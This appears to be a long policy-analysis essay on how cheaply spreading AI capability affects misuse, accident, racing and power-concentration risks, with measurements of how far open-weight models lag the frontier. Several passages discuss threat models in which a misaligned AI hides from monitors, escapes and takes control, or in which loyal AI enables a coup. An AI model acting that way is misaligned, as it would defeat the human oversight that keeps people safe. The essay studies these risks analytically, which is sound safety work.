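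Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would try to devastate civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide, belongs to this group. He expects that reducing their number would lower the risk only slightly, because nobody knows how destructive a future technology would be, and the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could be one, a thousand or a million. Halving the residual reduces it by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude, or 5 to 10% of a range spanning three to six orders, and Bostrom estimates that the risk would fall by about the same percentage. By the same reasoning, doubling the number of people who can use a dangerous model would add little to the risk, but increasing it from a thousand to a million would add a great deal.

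*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* is mainly a way of identifying dangers, and Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a critical essay, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. This objection is strong against scenarios that need hundreds of attackers but weak against those in which a single release could kill billions. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is moving towards easy mass destruction. His objection is more fundamental, because without such a trend it hardly matters how many people want to cause a catastrophe.

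### When attack beats defence

Much depends on whether a field is offence-dominant, meaning that attackers have the advantage even when both sides have the same tools. If a hacker breaches a hospital's defences using a better model than the hospital has, that doesn't show that cybersecurity is offence-dominant, because the better model could explain the breach.

The balance can also change as both sides improve. Garfinkel and Dafoe study this in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* using contest success functions, which give the attacker's chance of winning for any combination of the two sides' investments. In their simple models of invasions and of cyber attacks on software flaws, growing investment by both sides first favours the attacker and then, at higher levels, the defender.

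A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has ten flaws. The defender searches first and repairs whatever it finds, and then the attacker searches. Both have a tool that finds any given flaw with probability p. The chance that the defender misses a flaw and the attacker finds it is p(1 − p), so if the searches are independent,

attacker's chance of finding at least one open flaw = 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10

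With a poor tool (p = 1%), the attacker succeeds about 9% of the time, because it rarely finds anything. At p = 50%, it succeeds 94% of the time. At p = 99%, its success rate falls back to about 9%, because the defender has repaired nearly everything. If the defender's tool finds 90% of the flaws and the attacker's finds 50%, the attacker succeeds 40% of the time. In this example, the danger is greatest when everyone has mediocre tools. The example assumes that defenders use their tools and install every repair at once, which real organisations often fail to do.

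Opinion on real cyber conflict is divided. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists nine arguments that AI favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, weighed similar arguments and found no single answer. CNAS, a think tank, is more worried. In *Tipping the Scales* (2025), it notes that an attacker has to succeed only once, while a defender has a vast number of systems to protect. It adds that AI has traditionally helped defenders, but that several developments could now favour attackers, including the growing inference cost of the most capable systems. Higher inference costs could favour attackers if defenders have to pay to check every system they own, while attackers pay only for the targets they choose.

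Biology looks worse for defenders. According to *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, Casey Aveggio and colleagues at the RAND Corporation concluded in August 2025 that biology favours the attacker. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who also sees an asymmetry but thinks technology could conceivably shift the balance towards defence. These expert judgements give little indication of how much a given model changes the odds.

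### Hacking and smaller conspiracies

Cheap AI capability could also help people seize power. Conventional coup plotters have to recruit enough officers to control communications and keep other units in their barracks, and any recruit might betray them. If a good hacking model becomes widely available, a few people might be able to disrupt government communications or disable military systems at the decisive moment. More groups could then be large enough to attempt a coup.

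Forethought describes a scenario in which plotters hack an automated army and turn part of it against the government. The plotters have far better hacking tools than everyone else, which is less likely if AI capability is cheap. The army could use the same tools to find flaws in its own systems first, and if many suppliers built those systems, one flaw would be less likely to affect most of them.

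Disrupting a government is easier than taking control of it, however. A group that cuts off the defence ministry's communications for a day does not gain command of the army, but it may help a general who already commands a few battalions, particularly if soldiers follow whoever they think is winning. So the spread of hacking tools probably adds most to the danger from people who already have some force or authority. Outsiders can use these tools to cause chaos more easily than to change the government.

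Competing actors only partly address these risks, because they can't deter someone who wants destruction for its own sake and doesn't expect to survive. Forethought therefore recommends different degrees of sharing for different abilities. It says strategic advice should typically go to the public, hacking tools should go first to those who protect critical systems, and military research should stay out of general circulation but under the oversight of several government bodies. In 2026, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos model to selected defenders before anyone else, which resembles the policy for hacking tools, though it left one company to choose whom to protect.

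### A remedy that concentrates power

Bostrom argues that if destruction became easy enough, a general solution would require extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. States would have to intercept anyone who began to prepare an attack, and no country could opt out, because a pandemic could start from a single unpoliced territory.

Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive and alerts a human officer to anything suspicious, and the officer can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Cheap AI helps make it affordable, so the trend that puts dangerous capability in more hands also makes it cheaper to watch everybody.

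Bostrom acknowledges that the system could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government that fell into the wrong hands might never allow an alternative to emerge. Even a system that a careful government built and left on standby would amount to what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". His hypothesis would also allow the necessary global authority to come from a single superpower that dominates everyone else.

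The coup scenarios make this worse. In Bostrom's story, human officers review the alerts, and other people and machines watch the officers. If the state replaced these people with AI that obeyed only the head of state, nobody in the system would be left to refuse orders or warn the public. A leader planning a coup could also use the existing system to identify opponents.

Surveillance strong enough to stop misuse could therefore do more harm than the misuse. Suppose, for illustration, that it cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 2% but added five percentage points to the chance of a permanent tyranny. The surveillance would be worth having only if the tyranny were less than 1.6 times as bad as the catastrophe. Survivors of a disaster at Bostrom's threshold might rebuild, whereas Forethought warns that rulers with loyal AI might stay in power indefinitely. But a catastrophe that killed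 everyone would also be permanent.

Bostrom questions whether such a system must raise the risk of tyranny. Frightened voters might accept a far more brutal system after the first city is destroyed, and a restrained one built in calmer times could prevent that. The designers could also require several independent parties to consent before anyone saw a recording. This is a serious reply, but those parties would have to remain independent through a crisis, when a leader has the best excuse to override them. Hanson also warns against relying too much on governance.

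Controls on AI chips raise a milder version of the problem. Supporters often compare them with controls on uranium, but a government can guard uranium without monitoring the people who use the electricity it produces. AI chips do many kinds of ordinary work, so strict control over them gives the controller power over that work. Barnett's proposed regime would limit this intrusion by exempting small clusters, though any further gains in efficiency would create pressure to lower the size threshold.

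Narrower measures give the state less power over its citizens. Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies supply synthetic DNA, rather than letting everyone own a machine to make it, and having certain laboratories check the backgrounds of their staff. A government could require both without monitoring people uninvolved in such work. Bostrom warns that such measures protect against only some of the possible dangers, and perhaps only for a time.

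## Theoretical models of accident risk with many developers

Screening DNA orders and vetting laboratory staff can stop people who want to cause harm, but they do little to stop a well-meaning developer from building a system with unintended aims and losing control of it. If AI becomes cheap, more developers could make that mistake, but the danger doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to their number.

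### Adding up accidents

Suppose each developer of a sufficiently powerful system independently has a 1% chance of accidentally causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of N developers causes one is then 1 − 0.99^N, the same formula as for malicious users. This chance is about 3% for three developers, 26% for thirty and 63% for a hundred.

The 1% figure is invented, and independence is doubtful because developers read the same papers, hire each other's staff and often fine-tune the same open-weight models. The table shows how the total risk changes under other assumptions, which are also invented. Each developer's own risk is about 1% in every row except the last, where it starts at 1% and then falls.

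| Assumption | 3 developers | 30 developers | 100 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents are independent | 3% | 26% | 63% |
| Half of each developer's risk comes from a flaw they all share | 2% | 14% | 40% |
| All of the risk comes from a shared flaw | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Everyone's methods are either safe (90% likely) or leave each developer with a 10% risk | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Each newcomer's risk is 5% lower than its predecessor's | 3% | 15% | 18% |

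If a hundred firms fine-tune one base model and the only danger is a flaw in that model, the hundredth firm adds nothing to the chance of an accident. But if the flaw causes an accident, it does so at all hundred firms at once. If each firm has a 1% chance of an accident, the average number of accidents is one whether the risks are independent or shared. A shared flaw is therefore better than independent risks if a single accident would be fatal, and worse if society could survive accidents one at a time but not all together.

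The fourth row represents uncertainty about how hard alignment is. Here, going from thirty developers to a hundred adds little risk. If current methods work, they work for everybody, and if they don't, at least one of the first thirty developers will almost certainly fail.

Learning from other people's failures also limits the total risk, which never exceeds about 18% in the last row however many developers arrive. Such learning requires accidents that are small enough to survive and that developers don't hide. Newcomers may also be less careful than their predecessors. If ten developers each have a 1% risk and ninety others, with less money for testing, each have a 3% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 94%.

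Similar technology may also change how developers behave. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when competing firms choose to deploy AI. Some may wait to learn from their rivals' experiments. But if being first brings an advantage, firms may deploy too early, and this becomes more likely as their technologies become more alike. Shared methods could therefore make accidents less independent and each one more likely.

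Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, go further and assume that only the most advanced firm creates any risk. In their model, disaster happens when the frontier crosses an unknown threshold, so a rival that only reaches capabilities the leader already has adds no danger. That is reasonable if the threat comes from the technology itself, but not if it comes from how carefully each developer handles it. If a hundred laboratories store the same virus, for example, any one of them could still release it by accident.

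### The race to be first

Another reason to worry about the number of developers is that competition may make each one less careful. The standard model is from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first true AI, which they assume will be very powerful. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and some maximum µ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

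A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and it would then face ε more risk of disaster, at an expected cost of ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, which gives

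s = µ/(en), and so risk of disaster = 1 − µ/(en)

If µ is at least en, the teams choose total safety and the risk is zero. The number of teams matters because a team with many rivals will probably lose, so it expects less harm to itself from cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following risks of disaster:

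| What teams know | µ = 2, e = 1: two teams | five teams | µ = 2, e = ½: two teams | five teams | µ = 5, e = ½: two teams | five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% | 10% | 22% |

Danger usually rises with the number of teams, except in the middle row, where it falls from 3% to 1%. A team that knows it is strong can be careful, so only weak teams take large risks, and it is unlikely that all five are weak. Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger. A larger µ also reduces it, because skipping precautions then helps a team little compared with being good at the work.

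Cheap capability matters most directly in the case where every team's capability is public. The leading team always wins and takes as many precautions as its lead allows, so its safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e. With e = 1, the risk of disaster is 20% at a lead of 0.8 and 80% at a lead of 0.2. The leader therefore takes fewer precautions when anything helps the runner-up close the gap. In the earlier model of falling costs, efficiency gains that everyone shares don't close that gap, but leaked methods and released weights can narrow it.

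The finding that knowledge is dangerous depends on the teams choosing their safety levels once, with no chance to respond to one another. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms keep developing until they decide to stop, and each can see whether the other has stopped. A firm that stops knows its rival will notice and may stop too, which limits how far either will go. If news of a stop travels too slowly, both may continue until disaster is certain. The two results are compatible, since a developer that hurries because it knows a rival is close behind can still hold back more safely if it can verify that the rival has stopped.

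There is also a little experimental evidence. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play a simplified race and found that those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Players also responded to their opponent's last move. People's behaviour in a game is a weak guide to that of a company with lawyers and a board, but the first result agrees with the model's prediction that weaker teams take more risks.

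### Whether followers take part in the race

*Racing to the Precipice* gives every entrant the same chance of being the best. This assumption poorly describes a small firm that reproduces last year's frontier model for a hundredth of the leader's budget. Such a firm isn't competing to be first, so its arrival need not increase n. It can still have an accident, which the model leaves out because it includes only the winner's AI. The race argument therefore applies to perhaps half a dozen companies and governments near the frontier, while the accident sum applies to everyone behind them.

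Labs also need a reason to race, and the prize for arriving first may shrink if others can copy the result within months. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, shows how much could depend on the size of that prize. In his model, each lab chooses how much of its compute to devote to making its AI more capable. Arriving sooner improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab. A lab that speeds up therefore gets the whole benefit of its head start but bears only part of the danger.

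Gan's main case has three labs and a 75% chance of catastrophe when they race at full speed. He takes that figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets how much a head start counts so that the labs choose that speed. If a head start then counts for half as much, the risk falls to 49%. If it counts for nothing, the risk is 12%, and a common limit on research that maximises the labs' joint profits brings it to 6%. Making a head start count for nothing therefore closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common limit, but this falls to 69% if the assumed risk at full speed is 25%.

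If all labs published their capability findings immediately, rivals would catch up instantly and nobody could get ahead. The race would end, and the labs in Gan's model would slow to the pace of the common limit. But real imitation takes time, and the leader keeps its head start during the delay. Rapid imitation may even speed the leader up, since it has to keep inventing to keep any advantage. So cheap capability probably reduces the prize for leading but doesn't eliminate it.

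Decision-makers' beliefs about the benefits of winning an AI race may matter more than the actual benefits. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) examines the view that two powers face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the other does. It counters that the benefits of winning may be smaller than racers think, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who can't accept second place might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control.

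If more labs reach the frontier, the danger is greater in most of these models. Gan's figure rises from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. He assumes that when all labs move at the same speed, the industry's total hazard doesn't depend on how many there are, so the increase comes entirely from incentives. If each new lab instead adds its own hazard, labs may slow down, but the total risk still rises in every case he calculates, from one lab to five.

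Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They show that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts some of those resources from safety to speed. Giving every firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but whether it also makes that AI more dangerous depends on the size of the market. In a large enough market, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Cheaper compute could therefore make the outcome safer in one industry and more dangerous in another.

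Fear of catastrophe can also lead firms to stop racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms in a race where the danger depends on how far the leader has got ahead of safety research. Both firms race forever if the danger is low, but if it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader pauses when it has gone too far beyond what is safe while the follower catches up. This restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them. It also depends on firms knowing how great the danger is, because a firm that thinks the danger is small will keep racing.

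### When one optimist is enough

More actors can increase the danger even if nobody wants to win. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider people who all care about the common good but judge it differently. In 1859, any one of many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a landowner, did so thinking a few would do little harm, and they went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

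The same could happen with a decision to release a model's weights. Suppose several developers each have a model whose release would be harmful, with a true value of −1, but they can only estimate that value. Their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each developer releases its model if its own estimate is above zero. A single developer would release its model 16% of the time. With four developers, the chance that at least one releases is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. The risk rises even though each developer is as cautious as before, because the highest of many estimates is more likely to be far too high.

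A majority vote among five developers would cut the chance of a harmful release from 58%, when each acts alone, to about 3%, provided they all respect the result. Developers who can't communicate could instead allow a margin for error by acting only when their estimate of a proposal's value is high enough. If proposals vary in value about as widely as the estimates err, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of four developers should act only when its estimate exceeds 1. Both remedies become harder to use as capability gets cheaper, because developers must find one another to hold a vote and must guess how many others there are to set a margin, and neither remedy restrains a developer who ignores it.

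The curse also affects agreements to wait, because one defector can spoil a pause that requires everyone to take part. If each developer has a 90% chance of keeping to the agreement, the chance that all of them do is 73% with three developers and 35% with ten. But in 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, and the moratorium held until they met to settle guidelines the following year.

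Critics think the unilateralist's curse is less general than it sounds. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that people who know their own judgement is fallible will act more cautiously, so the curse isn't inherent in independent action. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without society's consent, and cites Bostrom and colleagues' admission that history doesn't clearly support their principle. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have opposed it.

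These are good reasons not to demand consensus for everything, but they are weaker when a mistake is irreversible, as releasing a model's weights is. A developer who has never heard of the curse also won't correct for it. However, developers' errors may not be independent. If all developers rely on the same safety tests, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and each additional developer will add less to the risk.

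### Stronger systems as guards

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome. This may not hold if that actor is far behind. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open-weight ones. If the closed models are aligned, he writes, they will have six months to warn people and prepare before a dangerous open-weight model appears, and will probably still have the advantage afterwards.

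If a hundred developers each run a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one is 63%. That chance falls to about 10% if the stronger systems stop nine accidents out of ten, and to 1% if they stop ninety-nine out of a hundred. A misaligned system would have to hide from monitors more capable than itself, break into computers those monitors had already patched, and compete for money and chips with rivals that had more of both.

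The lead has to last, and faster progress in efficiency would shorten Alexander's six months even if the leader's systems stayed as superior as before. Those systems also need permission to act. An aligned model used only to answer customers' questions protects nobody, but giving it authority to search other people's computers gives its owner a great deal of power. A larger lead improves the protection but also makes it easier for the owner to stage a coup.

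Even a much more capable system can't prevent every kind of harm. A misaligned AI trying to keep control of resources has to keep beating stronger opponents, so its success depends on its relative capability. But an AI that damages something irreplaceable, or helps release a pathogen, only has to succeed once. The case for containment is therefore strongest for a slow takeover by a weaker system and weakest for a sudden act of destruction.

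Above all, the leaders' systems have to be aligned, and Alexander himself says that nobody yet knows how to align them. Shared methods make the problem worse, because if followers copy the leader's techniques or train on its outputs, the flaw that makes their systems dangerous may also be present in the system that is supposed to stop them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the leaders' systems are aligned and stop nine accidents out of ten, and a 20% chance that they are misaligned and stop none. The hundred followers then have about a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and more than half of that comes from the cases in which the leaders' systems are misaligned.

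That figure leaves out what the leaders' own systems might do. If one of them escapes and takes control, it hardly matters how many small developers there are or how carefully they work, and effort spent on their standards would have been better spent on the leader. If the leader instead discovers the problem and shuts down or confines its system, that disaster is avoided, but there is no trustworthy system to limit the harm from small developers' accidents. Raising small developers' standards is worth most in this second case, and against harms that no such system could undo.

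## Measurements of how quickly frontier capability spreads

Scott Alexander's plan to have aligned closed models guard against dangerous open ones needs the closed models to have a head start, which he puts at about six months. Measurements of this head start, called the open-weight lag, ranged from about three to eight months in 2026. Most testers give an open-weight model a set of tasks, find the first closed model that did equally well, and count the months between the two releases.

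A short lag can still leave a large gap in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) tracks scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several hard tests. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51, the level OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. When GLM-5.2 was released, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. The lag also grows after release day until someone releases a better open model.

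### Why the estimates of the lag differ

Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged state-of-the-art closed models by an average of three months, or about 7 points. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found a lag of four months and 8 points for the period since January 2026. Eight points is roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The one-month difference between the two estimates is too small to show a trend. In Epoch AI's table, the uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6, the best open model listed, is 148 to 159, which includes GPT-5.5's score of 158.

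*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, covers only hacking. Models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. They also attacked simulated company networks, one of which takes 32 steps to take over and would occupy a human expert for about 20 hours. Open models were four to five months behind the frontier on the short tasks and nearly seven months behind on the networks, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI trusts the network result less because it has fewer networks than tasks and the networks have no active defenders. It also warns that the figures don't predict how soon open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that made some of the biggest jumps it has seen.

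AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported a longer lag. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. Results on the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report implied a lag of about two months. V4 Pro came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on three mathematics contests, but scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private test of rewriting programs in another language. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight than the two-month figure because CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results.

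*How far behind are open models* similarly finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. But it also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often rent Chinese models from outside hosts, and a badly configured host makes a model look worse than it is. CAISI guarded against this by running V4 Pro itself and reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores.

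Even for a single model, the lag depends on who measures it. CAISI (2026) also assessed GLM-5.2, which gives five estimates for the same release:

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Cyber capability (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Overall capability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
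| Simulated networks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

Later figures are near the top of this range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 result that puts GLM-5.3, the successor, six to seven months behind in cyber capability, and a September test on photographs of half-assembled furniture in which open models trailed by about seven months. The cyber lag may have grown since July, or Epoch AI's tests may be harder for open models than AISI's. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research had already found a lag of 5.7 months on another set of cyber tasks.

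Defenders can reasonably plan for frontier capability to spread in about half a year, or in four months if they want a pessimistic estimate.

### Cheaper tokens, cheaper tasks and less compute

Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text a few letters long. A model with a lower token price can still cost more per task if it uses more tokens. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. V4 Pro cost 23% less for each token it wrote and more than twice as much for each new token it read. For each correctly solved task, V4 Pro cost between 53% less and 41% more, depending on the test.

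AISI's figures can be used to compare the cost of similar capability over time, because each open model matched a closed one from a few months earlier. A 100-million-token attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with either of the closed models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. It cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, which are both open.

| Older closed model → newer open model | Fall in price for the same number of tokens | Fall in price for the same solved task |
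|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 → GLM-5.2 | 1.8-fold | 2.5-fold ($15.17 to $6.12) |
| Opus 4.5 → V4 Pro | 71-fold | 45-fold ($12.50 to $0.28) |

Token prices understate the saving in the first row and overstate it in the second. The task prices are advertised prices, and they cover only tasks that both models solved every time, which leaves out expensive failures on harder tasks. A 45-fold fall in five months would amount to about 9,000-fold in a year if it continued. That is implausible, so most of the difference must come from switching to a seller with a different profit margin and a differently built model, rather than from a steady trend.

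The fall in training compute is harder to measure, and Barnett's range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year partly reflects differences in what people count. In Mertens and colleagues' data, progress shared by the whole field comes to about 2.7-fold a year, but the least compute that any major developer needed for a modest fixed score fell about 7-fold a year. The second figure is a good measure of how fast developers catch up, but not of how fast the science advances, because the developer that used the least compute may have learned from someone else's expensive model.

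### Kimi K3

The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes it as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual weights of the network. For each token, the model activates only 104 billion of them, by choosing 16 of 896 specialised sub-networks, according to the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot credits the new design and better training data with a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over the previous generation.

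Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, reported Moonshot's claim that K3 performed "competitively" with Fable 5, then the most advanced model widely available. But CyberScoop quotes Moonshot as saying that K3's overall performance still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Within hours of its launch, K3 topped WebDev Arena, a blind programming comparison, ahead of every closed model, according to genaiassembling, in *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

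Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome, and measured how far it could get towards a working attack. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, while The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives 76% for the leading American models. K3 gained full control of the target in none of the 41 cases, compared with an average of 20 for the American models. On the 32-step network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the American models reached 28.5. Still, K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so those models' results show more capability than an ordinary customer gets.

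Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes. Vast.ai, which rents out chips and so has a commercial interest in the claim, says in *Kimi K3* that one machine with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips can run the model. A criminal group could rent such a machine instead of buying one, but it is far more powerful than a laptop. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year or less, so the lag is longer for a person at home than for someone with a rented server. Serving many customers is also much harder than running one copy. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it ran short of compute, according to genaiassembling.

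### Did Moonshot copy Claude?

In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused mostly Chinese actors of copying American models on an industrial scale. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes distillation using millions of questions sent through proxy accounts that hide who is asking. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that in July, Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. CyberScoop notes that he didn't say how the government got this information.

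Dario Amodei, writing for Anthropic, argues that distillation takes far less compute than training from scratch and can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it or beyond. Amodei has a commercial interest, because his company sells the models that others are allegedly copying. His technical point is still sound within limits, since a developer that relies on distillation needs a better model to copy.

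The Decoder suggests that K3's weak hacking scores result from distillation. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for cyber attacks, so a set of Claude's answers would contain plenty of ordinary programming but very little hacking. GLM-5.2 doesn't fit this explanation well. The White House memo had accused Chinese developers generally of distillation, yet CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in cyber capability than overall. Moonshot may also have put less effort into K3's hacking ability.

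Timing also limits how much K3 could have gained from copying Fable 5, which came out in June. Moonshot had at most a few weeks to use its answers before K3's launch, too late for the main part of training. Earlier Claude models could have contributed more. Distillation has probably contributed to the rapid progress of Chinese models, but no public evidence shows how much.

Alternatively, Moonshot may have had more compute than outsiders think. Kratsios also alleged that the company had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are subject to American export controls. Schwartz reports in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* that the Commerce Department is investigating whether Chinese firms are obtaining advanced chips.

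### What a four-month lag implies about budgets

With the delay formula from the model of falling costs, one can work backwards from a lag to a difference in budgets. Suppose everyone's efficiency improves by a factor g each year, and a follower matches the leader's old model L years later. Without any copying,

leader's compute for the old model ÷ follower's compute for the new one = g^L

With 6-fold yearly gains and a four-month lag, this is 6^(1/3), or about 1.8. The table gives calculated, not measured, results for other values.

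| Yearly efficiency gain g | Compute ratio for a 4-month lag | Compute ratio for an 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 60 | 3.9 | 15 |

Real differences seem to be larger. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5 and that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴, about one-eleventh as many, to train Kimi K2.5. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on the ECI, compared with GPT-5's 150. If efficiency improves 6-fold a year (g = 6), shared progress over that period would make up for a 2.3-fold difference in compute. To make up for the full eleven-fold difference, efficiency would have to improve about 170-fold a year, far outside Barnett's range.

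That result depends, though, on Epoch AI's compute figure for GPT-5, which Epoch labels speculative. If OpenAI used a third as much compute, the necessary rate drops to about 17-fold a year, which some estimates reach. Some leaders may also have wasted compute. By another speculative estimate, xAI used nearly eight times as much for Grok 4 as OpenAI did for GPT-5, and Grok 4 scored lower.

If the difference is real, distillation is one possible explanation, because the count of a student's compute leaves out the teacher's. Published methods are another, because a follower that reads which designs worked can skip the failed experiments, which account for most of a leader's research spending. This saves more on the total budget than on the final training run, however. Falling returns to compute could also matter. If better data now improves models more than bigger training runs do, the leader's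 extra chips give it less of an advantage. Efficiency estimates already reflect part of this, because they express every improvement as an equivalent amount of compute, and a data improvement is equivalent to more compute when extra compute improves models less.

The lag may instead be longer than Epoch AI's average suggests. With CAISI's eight-month lag and the highest efficiency estimate, the ratio is 15, and copying isn't needed as an explanation. The public figures aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

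All of these lags also start from the day a closed model goes on sale, but companies use their best models internally for months before that. If a company had three months of private use, a measured lag of four months would mean an actual lag of seven, and the compute ratio at g = 6 would rise from 1.8 to 2.8. Open-weight developers hold models back as well, but Moonshot published K3's weights within about two weeks of its launch. The period of private use matters most for power concentration, because a company that wanted to exploit its advantage would be unlikely to start by selling access to the model.

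### Who holds the lead, and who can keep it

No single company is securely in first place. In Epoch AI's table, the highest ECI score passed from OpenAI to Google in November 2025, back to OpenAI in December, to Google in February 2026 and to OpenAI again in March. By July, Fortune was describing Anthropic's Fable 5 as the most advanced model widely available. Some of these changes are well within the margin of error (Google lost the lead in December by 0.7 points). GPT-4 still holds the record for the longest time in first place, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The lead keeps moving among the same few American companies, and no open-weight developer has joined them. This rotation makes it harder for one of these companies to dominate the others, but it doesn't give anyone outside the group a share of the lead.

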